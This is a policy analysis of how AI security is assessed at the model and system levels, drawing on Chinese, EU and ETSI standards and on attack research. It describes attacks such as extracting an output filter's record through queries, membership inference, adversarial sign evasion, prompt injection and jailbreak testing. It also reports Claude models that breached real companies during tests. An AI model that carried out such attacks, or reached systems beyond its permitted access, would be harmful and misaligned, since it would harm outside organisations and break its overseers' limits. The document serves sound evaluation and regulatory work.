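An output filter can leak data that the model itself does not contain. Some text generators come with a filter that blocks any passage copied word for word from the training data. The filter needs a record of that data, and an attacker who can work out when it blocks a passage can learn what the record contains. In an experiment with three language models, researchers added to the filter's record 1,000 private keys, the secret codes with which computers prove their identity, that the models had not been trained on. An attacker who could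 only send queries still recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch the attack to most of a year, which would partly offset the weakness the filter introduced.

Filters for suspicious queries create a similar risk. A supplier that offers face matching over a network might compare queries from all its customers to catch an attacker who tests disguises from several accounts. In a simulation of such a filter, Debenedetti and colleagues could tell without error which of 2,000 pictures other users had already submitted. A customer might therefore discover whose photograph another customer had checked. Comparing queries only within each account would prevent this, but would miss an attacker who uses several accounts.

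They found the same conflict in a defence against poisoning. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without handing over their data, and the defence reduces the influence of participants whose contributions look too similar. In a test with face photographs, the defence let an attacker determine with 85 per cent accuracy whether a particular participant was taking part. Without that help, even an attacker with unrealistically good information reached only 67.5 per cent.

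Most of these experiments used systems the researchers had built, and some of the attacks require the ability to add training data. But one attack worked on GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant with millions of users. The researchers inferred from the behaviour of its filter that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

Faults outside a model can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributes these incidents to a misconfigured test.

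### Is security a property of models at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer questions about safety at the level of the model alone. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. The model could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

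This supports the third premise, that it is whole systems that help or harm people. Findings about models are still meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, in which the user wants the harmful result, and they say that their argument applies less strongly to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. Some questions are about the model itself, such as whether a slight change to a picture alters a classifier's answer, or whether a language model continues a passage from its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context, and they see some use in testing models.

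Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protective measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Assessments can be divided in the same way. An assessor can make a finding about a model alone, but a verdict on the deployed system requires more than that finding.

The simulator study suggests that examining the model is useful even if only the system matters in the end. Knowing a model's weaknesses helps a tester choose the attacks and conditions for a test of the whole system. Someone who had tried only the original attacks would have seen 150 runs without a violation and might have approved the car. The detectors' results at each distance showed that recognition was much weaker far from the sign, so the car was safe only because it could brake late. From this,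 the researchers knew which attack to try next.

The finding on the model also indicates how much protection the rest of the system must provide. Raff and colleagues may be right that most companies can manage without a robust model, but a company can't know whether it is one of them until it knows how easily attackers can fool its model.

### Certifying once and reusing the result

If a thousand offices buy the same face matcher, testing it a thousand times seems wasteful. A laboratory could certify the algorithm once, as NIST's programme does for implementations of ciphers, and every buyer could rely on the certificate.

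The objection is right about the finding on the algorithm. The matcher's robust accuracy is the same in every office that installs it unchanged, so nobody needs to measure it again. A joint assessment still requires two findings, but not two new sets of tests for every installation.

The offices cannot reuse the verdict, and even the finding holds only under certain conditions. For example, a supplier who adds a duplicate filter before a certified training procedure can no longer advertise the certified value of ε. A useful certificate would state what data the proof covers, what attacks the testers tried, and what the input passes through before it reaches the model. Someone who knows the particular system then has to check whether these conditions still hold. This may take an afternoon if the supplier has changed nothing, but much longer if it has added filters or retrained the model.

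### Controls that later disappear

A joint verdict could also hide a weak algorithm. Suppose that at one door, disguises fool the matcher 25 per cent of the time, and a badge check stops nine in ten of the attackers who get past it. A second door has no badge check, but disguises fool its matcher only 2.5 per cent of the time. Both doors admit 2.5 per cent of disguised attackers and might receive the same grade, which would not show that the first door relies on its badge check. If the badge reader breaks, or a manager removes it because of the queues, the first door will admit 25 per cent of disguised attackers.

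An application may lose a protection that did not look like a security measure. Wang and colleagues varied how a simulated car tracked signs and how hard it braked. At 35 miles per hour, an unmodified attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded under any of three tracking settings when the car braked hard, but succeeded in up to 50 per cent of runs when it braked more gently. The braking distance, v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a, explains most of the change. Braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the car in about 20 metres, while braking at 3.4 takes about 36. With gentle braking, the car must recognise the sign from much further away, where the attack hid it almost completely. A manufacturer that softened the braking for passengers' comfort would therefore remove the protection without changing the detector or any part its security staff considered their responsibility.

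This objection is sound against a joint assessment that produces a single grade, but much weaker against one that reports the findings separately and lists the controls the verdict depends on. The owner of the weaker matcher would then know that removing the badge reader invalidates the verdict, and the car manufacturer would know that braking distance matters for security. Somebody still has to read the list before making a change, and three years after the assessment that may well not happen. An assessor can reduce the danger by setting an expiry date, or by requiring the model to meet a minimum standard where a control is likely to fail. Either measure costs money, and a minimum standard may exclude a cheap system that would have been secure enough.

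### General models and their unknown uses

The company that makes a general language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to summarise novels or to issue passes for a server room, so it cannot assess the application. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a related split in work on safety. In "downstream" work, traditional safety engineers examine a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. "Upstream" work, on general models, typically concerns matters that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model produces instructions for making a bomb.

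The objection limits who can judge the algorithm and its application together, and when. When a model is released, there is often no deployed system to judge yet, so the maker can report only on the model and on any service it runs itself. The customer who builds the pass-issuing assistant can assess that application later. A car manufacturer that buys a detector is in a similar position, since only the manufacturer knows the car's stopping distance.

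The division works only if the maker gives the customer enough information. If the maker reports that the model follows hostile instructions in 2 per cent of tests, but doesn't describe the instructions or say whether the testers adapted them after each failure, the customer cannot tell whether the figure applies to visitors' emails. A large customer may be able to run its own tests, but a small office will probably have to rely on the maker. If the maker replaces the model next month without telling customers, neither will have test results for the new model. The maker can also help by testing a few typical uses in advance, such as reading email or searching documents, as long as nobody mistakes these tests for an assessment of every use.

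### Open weights

An algorithm and its application are hardest to assess together when the model has open weights, meaning that its maker has published the learned parameters for anyone to download. The maker may also have offered the model through a website with an output filter, a query limit and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without these protections, so a favourable verdict on the website is no evidence that the downloaded copy is secure.

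The argument still holds for an office that builds its door around an open model. A burglar who runs another copy at home does not open the office's door by doing so. But he can study the parameters, so the assessor has to assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The traffic-sign research indicates how much this knowledge can matter. After allowing for the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues calculated that one hiding attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time when its designers knew the detector, and 12 per cent when they had to prepare it on a different one.

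An attacker who downloads an open model to use its abilities against others chooses the system it runs in and leaves out the controls. The maker can assess the model before releasing it, but cannot reach a joint verdict on model and application that covers everyone who downloads it. An assessor can judge each known deployment, but the decision to publish has to rest on findings about the model and on what protects people outside any system the maker controls.

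Narayanan and Kapoor draw a less worrying conclusion, suggesting that publishing a model's parameters may not make much difference to safety if most defences against misuse lie outside the model anyway. They propose measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technology. They judged this risk low for open models in the automated discovery of software flaws, but substantial in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. These estimates concern the models of early 2024 and need repeating as models become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that closed models have an advantage, because their operators can review an account's past queries, identify malicious use and suspend the user.

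Some protections remain after a developer publishes a model because they do not depend on an operator. Differential privacy is one, provided the developer's proof covers data filtering as well as training. Other protections need an operator to act. When somebody discovers a new weakness, the maker of a network service can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

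## China's standard: separate requirements for algorithm technology and algorithm services

China has a national standard that sets separate requirements for algorithms and the services that use them. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (GB/T 42888-2023) on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. The T marks a recommended standard, which companies may choose to follow, and regulators can use it as a reference for their own assessments. *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (Yao, Shangguan et al., 2023), a white paper that appeared three months before the standard, calls it China's first national standard on AI security.

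### Two kinds of provider

The standard defines an algorithm provider as an organisation that uses machine learning algorithms to carry out specific functions. It distinguishes technology providers, which develop and supply the algorithmic technology, from service providers, which offer services that use it. The company that trained the office's face matcher is a technology provider. If it also runs face matching over a network for banks, it is a service provider too, and presumably has to meet both sets of requirements.

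The office is harder to classify. It fits the general definition because it uses an algorithm for a specific function, but it did not develop the matcher and sells no service. The standard classifies organisations by what they provide, whereas the test used so far classifies properties by whether someone can check them without naming the system. The two usually agree, but the office's threshold, lockout and guard belong to the application whether or not the office counts as a service provider.

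The standard also defines an algorithm lifecycle with five stages: design and development, verification and validation, deployment and running, maintenance and upgrade, and retirement. According to a note in the standard, services are generally in the deployment and running stage. According to Yao and colleagues, the technology requirements apply at every stage, so a model in daily use is covered by both the technology and the service requirements. Protecting the matcher's parameter file on the office's computer could plausibly fall under either set.

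### The outline and the process

Companies that sell the standard publish its scope, four definitions and table of contents in their catalogues, and charge several hundred dollars for a full English translation. The table of contents shows which topics the drafters treated separately and at what length, but not what a provider must do or which tests an assessor runs.

| Part | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
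| Clause 5 | Algorithm technology: requirements, then assessment methods | 2–9 |
| Clause 6 | Algorithm services: requirements, then assessment methods | 9–11 |
| Clause 7 | The assessment process | 11–13 |
| Annex A | Requirements for recommendation services | 14–20 |
| Annex B | Assessment methods for recommendation services | 21–28 |

The main text has about seven pages on technology and about two on services. The annexes fill 15 of the 29 pages and deal only with recommendation services, such as an app that chooses which videos to show, so the standard as a whole has more pages on services than on technology. Both annexes are normative, meaning they contain requirements and not just advice. Someone assessing the office door would probably have no use for them and would have to judge the service from the two pages of clause 6.

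Clause 4.2 sorts the requirements into levels, though the catalogues give neither the number of levels nor the differences between them. Clause 7 sets out a single assessment process for both technology and services, in which the assessor prepares the assessment, draws up a scheme, carries it out, reaches a conclusion and writes a report.

A single assessment process saves work for a company that provides both the algorithm technology and the service, but it does not ensure that the assessor considers them together. An assessor could go through the same steps once for the matcher and once for the door without checking whether the door makes up for the matcher's weaknesses. The headings don't show whether clause 7 requires that check.

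### Did the requirements for services come later?

Shangguan, Hu and colleagues (2021) completed an earlier draft, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, on 27 July 2021. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated it, describes it as guidelines for developers of machine learning models and procedures for assessing how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021) mentions risks in machine learning and safety measures during design and development. Neither description mentions services, which suggests that the requirements for services came later. But the descriptions are only one or two sentences long and may have left services out, as the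 title of the final standard does.

The dates fit the same explanation. The public could comment on the draft standard from 4 August to 2 October 2021. On 27 August, while that consultation was still open, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The final rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, took effect on 1 March 2022.

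The best evidence is that the standard lists the same five types of algorithm, in the same order, as Article 2 of the final rules: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, and dispatch work or make decisions. The rules came out more than a year and a half before the standard, so the standard's drafters very probably took the list from them.

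The rules also gave companies a reason to want an assessment method. Article 8 requires providers of recommendation services to check their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results regularly. Under Article 24, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file a self-assessment report within ten working days of starting. Article 27 requires such a service to carry out a security assessment, and Article 28 lets the authorities do their own assessments of algorithms. None of these articles explains how to do an assessment, so a standard with fifteen pages of requirements and methods for recommendation services would be useful to both companies and the authorities.

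The rules are a weaker explanation for clause 6, whose heading covers algorithm services in general. Yao and colleagues list the standard as a general one and name other standards as support for the rules on recommendation and generated content. The drafting group also grew from 18 organisations to 34. The new members included Beijing Xiaoju Technology, which runs the ride-hailing service DiDi and uses software to dispatch drivers, but also the face recognition company SenseTime and several universities, so the change in membership proves little.

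The drafters most likely started with a standard for developers and added requirements for services between autumn 2021 and May 2023, when the white paper described them. The recommendation rules were probably the main reason for the annexes. They may also have prompted clause 6, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### One word for safety and security

The recommendation rules make providers responsible for "algorithmic security". They also forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and protect the pay and rest of workers who get their jobs from an algorithm. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so finding all this in one set of rules is less surprising in Chinese than it would be to an English-speaking security engineer.

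Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety". The official English title of SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) uses "security". CSET's translation of the same standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, uses "Safety" in its title and describes the purpose as improving both safety and security.

Yao and colleagues start from the familiar properties of confidentiality, integrity, availability and resistance to attack. They add reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy, which a discussion of AI *anquan* generally has to consider. The office's matcher has an *anquan* problem if it makes errors in low winter sun or rejects older employees more often than younger ones, even if nobody has attacked it.

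*Anquan* can also cover political content. In the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a Chinese draft standard on training data, the translators explain that the standard's idea of safety and security includes protecting people's physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A language model could therefore resist every attack in a laboratory and still fail an *anquan* assessment because it criticised the Party when a user asked it to.

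This wider meaning makes examining the service more important, because many of the added harms depend on who uses it and how. The Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), which cites both GB/T 42888 and the recommendation rules, counts an algorithm as secure if nobody can maliciously exploit or attack it and if it creates no systemic risks, violations of users' rights or ethical problems. Companies must test an algorithm before launch, and the specification suggests white-box and black-box methods. It then recommends releasing the algorithm to a small group first and surveying a sample of users, for instance to check whether some unfairly get worse discount coupons than others. A laboratory with only the model cannot check this, because the result depends on the platform's customers and what the platform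 offers them.

The 2025 standard for generative AI services also treats the model separately, with one chapter each for training data, the model and security measures. It followed a February 2024 technical document that covered the same three subjects. Jia's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* calls that document the first in which a national body set substantive requirements for assessing the *anquan* of AI algorithms. This claim is hard to reconcile with GB/T 42888, which SAMR issued six months before the document.

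A buyer who reads in English that a Chinese product has passed a "security assessment" should therefore ask what the assessors examined. They may have tried to fool the model, checked its output about politics, or both.

### A recent standard from Sichuan

A regional association has since published a standard based partly on GB/T 42888. Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), or T/CSAS 0030-2025, took effect on 29 December 2025. According to the drafting note, Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *人工智算法安全评估规范 编制说明* (2025), the new standard draws on the structure and assessment process of the national one and extends it to deep learning and large models. It replaces the division between technology and services with two main chapters, one on discriminative algorithms, which assign inputs to categories,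 and one on generative algorithms, which produce new text, pictures or sound.

For discriminative algorithms, the standard requires testing with white-box and black-box attacks. It also calls for developers to use adversarial training. For generative algorithms, testers try prompt injection and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They also test long sequences of prompts and check whether an emergency stop works when the model produces harmful content.

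The results feed into four measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and the refusal rate is the share of inputs that a generative model declines to answer. The degree of model theft is the share of inputs on which an attacker's copy gives the same answer as the original. The fourth measure is the average number of queries a successful attack needs. The standard gives example thresholds for four levels, which assessors may change to suit the use:

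| Measure | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (discriminative) | over 30% | at most 30% | at most 10% | at most 5% |
| Refusal rate (generative) | under 30% | at least 30% | at least 90% | at least 95% |
| Degree of model theft (both) | over 30% | at most 30% | at most 10% | at most 5% |
| Average queries per successful attack (both) | under 5 | at least 5 | at least 10 | at least 30 |

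Assessors should treat these figures with caution. The standard describes adversarial examples as inputs with changes that people can hardly notice, but sets no numerical limit on the changes. Without a limit, an attack success rate of 5 per cent means little, because a tester who allows only very slight changes will get a lower rate from the same model. The definition also leaves out obvious alterations, so it may not cover the wigs and printed glasses that the office has to worry about.

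The threshold for theft does not work for models with few possible answers. A spam filter, for example, has only two, so a "copy" that guesses at random will agree with it about half the time. The filter can therefore reach only the basic level, even if the attacker has learned nothing. With ten categories, random guesses agree 10 per cent of the time, which rules out the strict level. The query threshold is low even at the strict level. A program can send thirty queries over a network in seconds, and a person at the office door could make thirty attempts in under an hour, despite the lockouts.

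A model that refuses everything also scores well on refusal rate. In the standard's example, testers ask only questions about prohibited content, so they would not notice if the model refused harmless requests, such as summarising a novel.

The assessor combines the measures into a weighted average. In the example, a text generator refuses 96 per cent of the prohibited requests, which scores 96 points, and a model theft figure of 5 per cent scores 95. Five experts gave the two measures equal weight, so the total is 95.5, and any total of at least 75 counts as strict. A model that refused only 20 per cent of the prohibited requests but was equally hard to copy would score 57.5. That would place it at the enhanced level, which the standard recommends for high-risk uses, although its refusal rate alone is only basic.

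The standard covers the service only in part. For a deployed discriminative algorithm, assessors test firewalls, access permissions and the encryption of the model's parameters. For a deployed generative algorithm, they instead test filters on the model's output and controls on how people use it. Other requirements cover monitoring, updates and, for discriminative algorithms, a way to return to an earlier version. Many of these are protections that an application adds. Under an annex, testers also leave network timeouts out of the refusal rate, so that a fault in the service does not improve the model's result.

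But none of the four measures records whether the firewall or the permissions worked. Assessors may add other measures, and the report has to list any problems they found, but as written, the formula for the grade need not include the service at all. The intended use affects only the level an algorithm should reach. The strict level is meant for uses such as national security and the military. In the example, the text generator receives this grade without any description of who will use it, what tools it can call or what happens to its answers.

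## What European, American and international texts assess

China's standard treats algorithm technology and algorithm services as separate objects of assessment. Most European, American and international texts name only one object, the AI system. But the attacks they list are mostly on models and training data, so the difference is smaller than it looks. To know what a certificate would cover, a buyer has to check the text's requirements for both the model and the rest of the system.

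### A duty on systems that lists attacks on models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act follows the pattern of European product safety law. The Commission's AI Office (2025) described it in webinar slides as technology neutral and focused on AI systems. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it is intended for use in a sensitive area, such as biometrics, employment or law enforcement.

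Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use or performance. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Act's examples are manipulated datasets, inputs designed to trigger mistakes, model flaws, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. All of these concern the model or its data rather than passwords, networks or security guards.

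Yet the article sets no minimum robust accuracy and no maximum ε. The provider's measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so judging them requires knowing what the system does and where it is used. The assessor judges the system as a whole and may need findings about the model as evidence.

Whether Article 15 of the Act applies depends on how a system is used. A matcher that controls an office door is probably not high-risk, because the Act's preamble excludes identity checks whose only purpose is to give people secure access to premises. Article 15 would apply if the police used the same matcher, with the same robust accuracy, to look for suspects in a crowd.

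Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines its classification and human involvement makes no difference, according to Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act*. The supplier of the police system could not escape Article 15 by having an officer confirm every match, although the officer might help it comply. The supplier also could not escape it by dividing the product into a face finder, a matcher and a ranking program and presenting each as harmless. The draft treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, expressly to prevent circumvention.

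### A duty on models that partly concerns buildings

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Article 55, in that chapter, covers the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

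The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks. The provider must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

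The adversarial testing that Article 55 requires examines the model itself. A tester can measure how often a jailbreak gets past the model's training without knowing which products will contain the model. Much of the cybersecurity duty concerns thieves who might copy the parameters and employees who might leak them. An assessor must examine the data centre itself to check that nobody can carry the parameter file out of it. The parameters could be very well guarded even if the model obeys every hostile instruction in an email. Article 55 therefore applies to models, but some of what it requires is security of the application, in this case on the provider's own servers.

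*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. One difficulty arises from how the two articles fit together. If a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model that is not capable enough to fall under Article 55, Article 15 still makes the company responsible for the model's resistance to attack, although it may never have seen the model's parameters. The model's maker does not have to carry out the adversarial tests that Article 55 requires. It usually has to supply certain documentation, but the Act exempts makers of free and open-source models in this category from that as well.

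### The Joint Research Centre's reasons

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest official explanation of why Article 15 applies to whole systems. It analysed the article as the Commission had proposed it, before the Act was final.

One of its reasons is legal. The cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, not directly to its internal parts, and a model is an essential component of an AI system but not an AI system on its own. The requirement would therefore still apply to the whole system even if the model were perfectly secure. This reason explains what the law covers, but not whether that scope was a good choice.

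Techniques for securing models have limits, but the Joint Research Centre concluded that a system may still comply if measures elsewhere reduce its risks effectively. The provider should begin with a risk assessment that takes the system's design into account, then combine established security practices with controls specific to AI. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that companies should improve a system's design before they pay for a robust model.

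A small calculation shows how the two levels trade off under this reading. Suppose that a provider may let at most 1 per cent of attacks succeed, that an attack fools the model with probability q, and that the later checks miss it with probability b. Then

b ≤ 0.01/q

To keep the share of disguises that succeed overall to 1 per cent, the later checks have to stop 96 per cent of those that fool the matcher if a quarter do, and 99 per cent if all do. The Act sets no such target, so the provider has to choose one and justify it.

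The Joint Research Centre also recognised that other measures cannot always make up for the model's weaknesses, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging techniques. A likely example is a system whose output takes effect immediately and which no independent sensor or person can check. Its b is 1, so the model would have to meet the whole target by itself, and the known defences may not achieve that.

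The report analyses a draft law at a high level and contains no experiments. Its main conclusion still fits Article 15, which kept its focus on systems. That conclusion no longer describes the whole Act, because Article 55 now places duties directly on the makers of certain models.

### Later dates, and a second law

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which applies from 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left those on general-purpose models in place.

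| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the AI Office can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As a result, the Commission can enforce cybersecurity requirements for the most capable models sixteen months before anyone has to show that a high-risk system is secure. According to Mondaq, systems already in service on the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is unclear. A face recognition system that enters service in November 2027 may therefore avoid Article 15 for years. Retraining its model may or may not count as a significant design change,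 since it can alter every security property of the model without changing the rest of the product.

The office door is more likely to come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products in general. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*, the Act has been in force since December 2024. Manufacturers' reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and the general compliance deadline is December 2027.

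Some products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Encrypted updates and strong passwords alone are not enough, because the manufacturer must also address poisoning and adversarial inputs. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements does not count as meeting the accuracy and robustness requirements, which Article 15 lists separately.

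### prEN 18282, a draft for systems that deals mostly with models

Article 15 is too general to test against, so in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details by April 2025. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is harmonised, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed the April deadline and a second one in August 2025, and that these delays were one reason for the Omnibus.

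The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in October 2026. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, law firm bulletin, 2 December 2026), but not with Article 15.

The relevant text for the cybersecurity requirement is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft of cybersecurity specifications. On 7 May 2026 the drafting committee sent it out for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, gave the public in Germany until 15 July to comment. In the same month, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg list, still listed the draft as under development. According to the European Parliament, every requested standard except the one on quality management was still under development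 in October. A catalogue entry for the draft gives what looks like a provisional publication date of 12 January 2027.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry, which may speed up their publication. Comments from the enquiry are then held over until the next version. If the committee uses this route for prEN 18282, the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

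The draft assesses high-risk AI systems, though providers of other systems may also use it. It covers only cybersecurity issues specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards, so a system could meet every requirement in it and still have "1234" as its administrator password. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in the introduction that the security of an AI system also depends on its infrastructure and ordinary software.

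The provider must first determine the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then select measures. The draft groups the measures under five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each problem has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it, the five verbs of Article 15. A further clause covers threats to generative models.

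These verbs cover measures on both the algorithm and the application. The draft defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack, by technical or organisational means. At the office door, adversarial training would be a way to prevent evasion by acting on the model, while a pass that opens only the lobby would control the consequences by acting on the application. Detection may take place during training, deployment or operation, so it can concern either the algorithm or the application.

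The testing clause is closer to a laboratory's list. It has separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and exploitation of the model or algorithm, followed by composite tests, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. Under adversarial testing, one heading covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, without which a robust accuracy figure means little.

CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is good enough. But the draft also lets a provider use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. It does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Two police systems that start with equally weak matchers might both conform, one by improving the matcher and the other by adding checks around it. That agrees with the Joint Research Centre's reasoning,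 but it also means that a buyer could learn little about the matcher from conformity alone.

The draft defines data poisoning and model flaws more broadly than readers might expect. Data poisoning includes the manipulation of data that a system retrieves while in use, whereas Article 15 mentions only training data. Under the draft's definition, a visitor who plants a false document in a retrieval store has poisoned the data, even though the model is unchanged. A model flaw can lie in the configuration, which includes system prompts and integration settings. An office that wrote a careless system prompt could therefore find a "model flaw" in its report even if nothing is wrong with the model it bought.

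The third is the adversarial example, which involves only a small perturbation of an ordinary input and so would exclude a disguise such as a wig. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and includes no limit on the size of the change, so an assessor who starts from evasion would have to consider disguises that one who starts from adversarial examples might ignore.

### ETSI's 72 provisions

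The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)'s *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, sets minimum requirements for AI models and systems generally, including those built on deep neural networks. It is not limited to high-risk systems or to attacks specific to AI. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards of their own. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies.

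The standard has thirteen principles in five phases. The four principles of secure design concern staff awareness, designing for security, managing threats and human responsibility. The five principles of secure development concern protecting assets, protecting infrastructure, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, and testing. Secure deployment has one principle, on communication with users. Maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring. The last principle covers the disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life.

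ETSI assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it within their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity, end-users use the system, and "affected entities" need not interact with it. The office fits these roles better than it fitted the Chinese division between technology providers and service providers. It is a system operator and the custodian of its 200 templates. If it adapted the matcher to its own staff, it would also become a developer.

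The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 are requirements, marked by the word "shall", and 23 are recommendations. The table sorts ten of the 72 by whether someone could check the property concerned without knowing the system in which the model will be used.

| Provision, in brief | Who | Force | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Developers, operators | shall | Algorithm |
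| Document where public training data came from, since someone may have poisoned it | Developers | shall | Algorithm |
| Check that outputs do not let others reconstruct the model or its training data | Developers | should | Algorithm |
| Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Developers, operators | shall | Both |
| Test all models, applications and systems before release | Developers | shall | Both |
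| Check and clean data and inputs | Developers, custodians, operators | shall | Both |
| Grant the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Developers, operators | shall | Application |
| Limit attacks through a network interface, for instance by capping the query rate | Developers | shall | Application |
| Log the actions of the system and its users | Operators | shall | Application |
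| Be able to restore a known good state | Operators | should | Application |

Some of these placements are debatable. A record of where the photographs came from describes the matcher's training, which stays the same wherever the matcher is used, but the record does not make the matcher harder to fool. The check on outputs falls under the algorithm when it concerns what the model returns to any query, and under the application when it concerns how many queries a customer may send.

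The table also shows that a provision's level does not depend on who must carry it out. For example, developers must limit attacks through the interfaces they offer to customers, which protects the application, while a system operator that wants to use a published model must repeat the evaluations of the algorithm. Only about half a dozen of the 72 provisions concern the algorithm alone. Far more deal with training staff, keeping inventories, managing access and telling people about risks.

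The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is the most important one for the model, and also the vaguest. It specifies no class of attacks, no limit on alterations and no acceptable rate of failure. No existing face matcher could meet it if it were read literally. According to the standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee that wrote the standard, is less cautious in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), which quotes him as promising organisations "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design.

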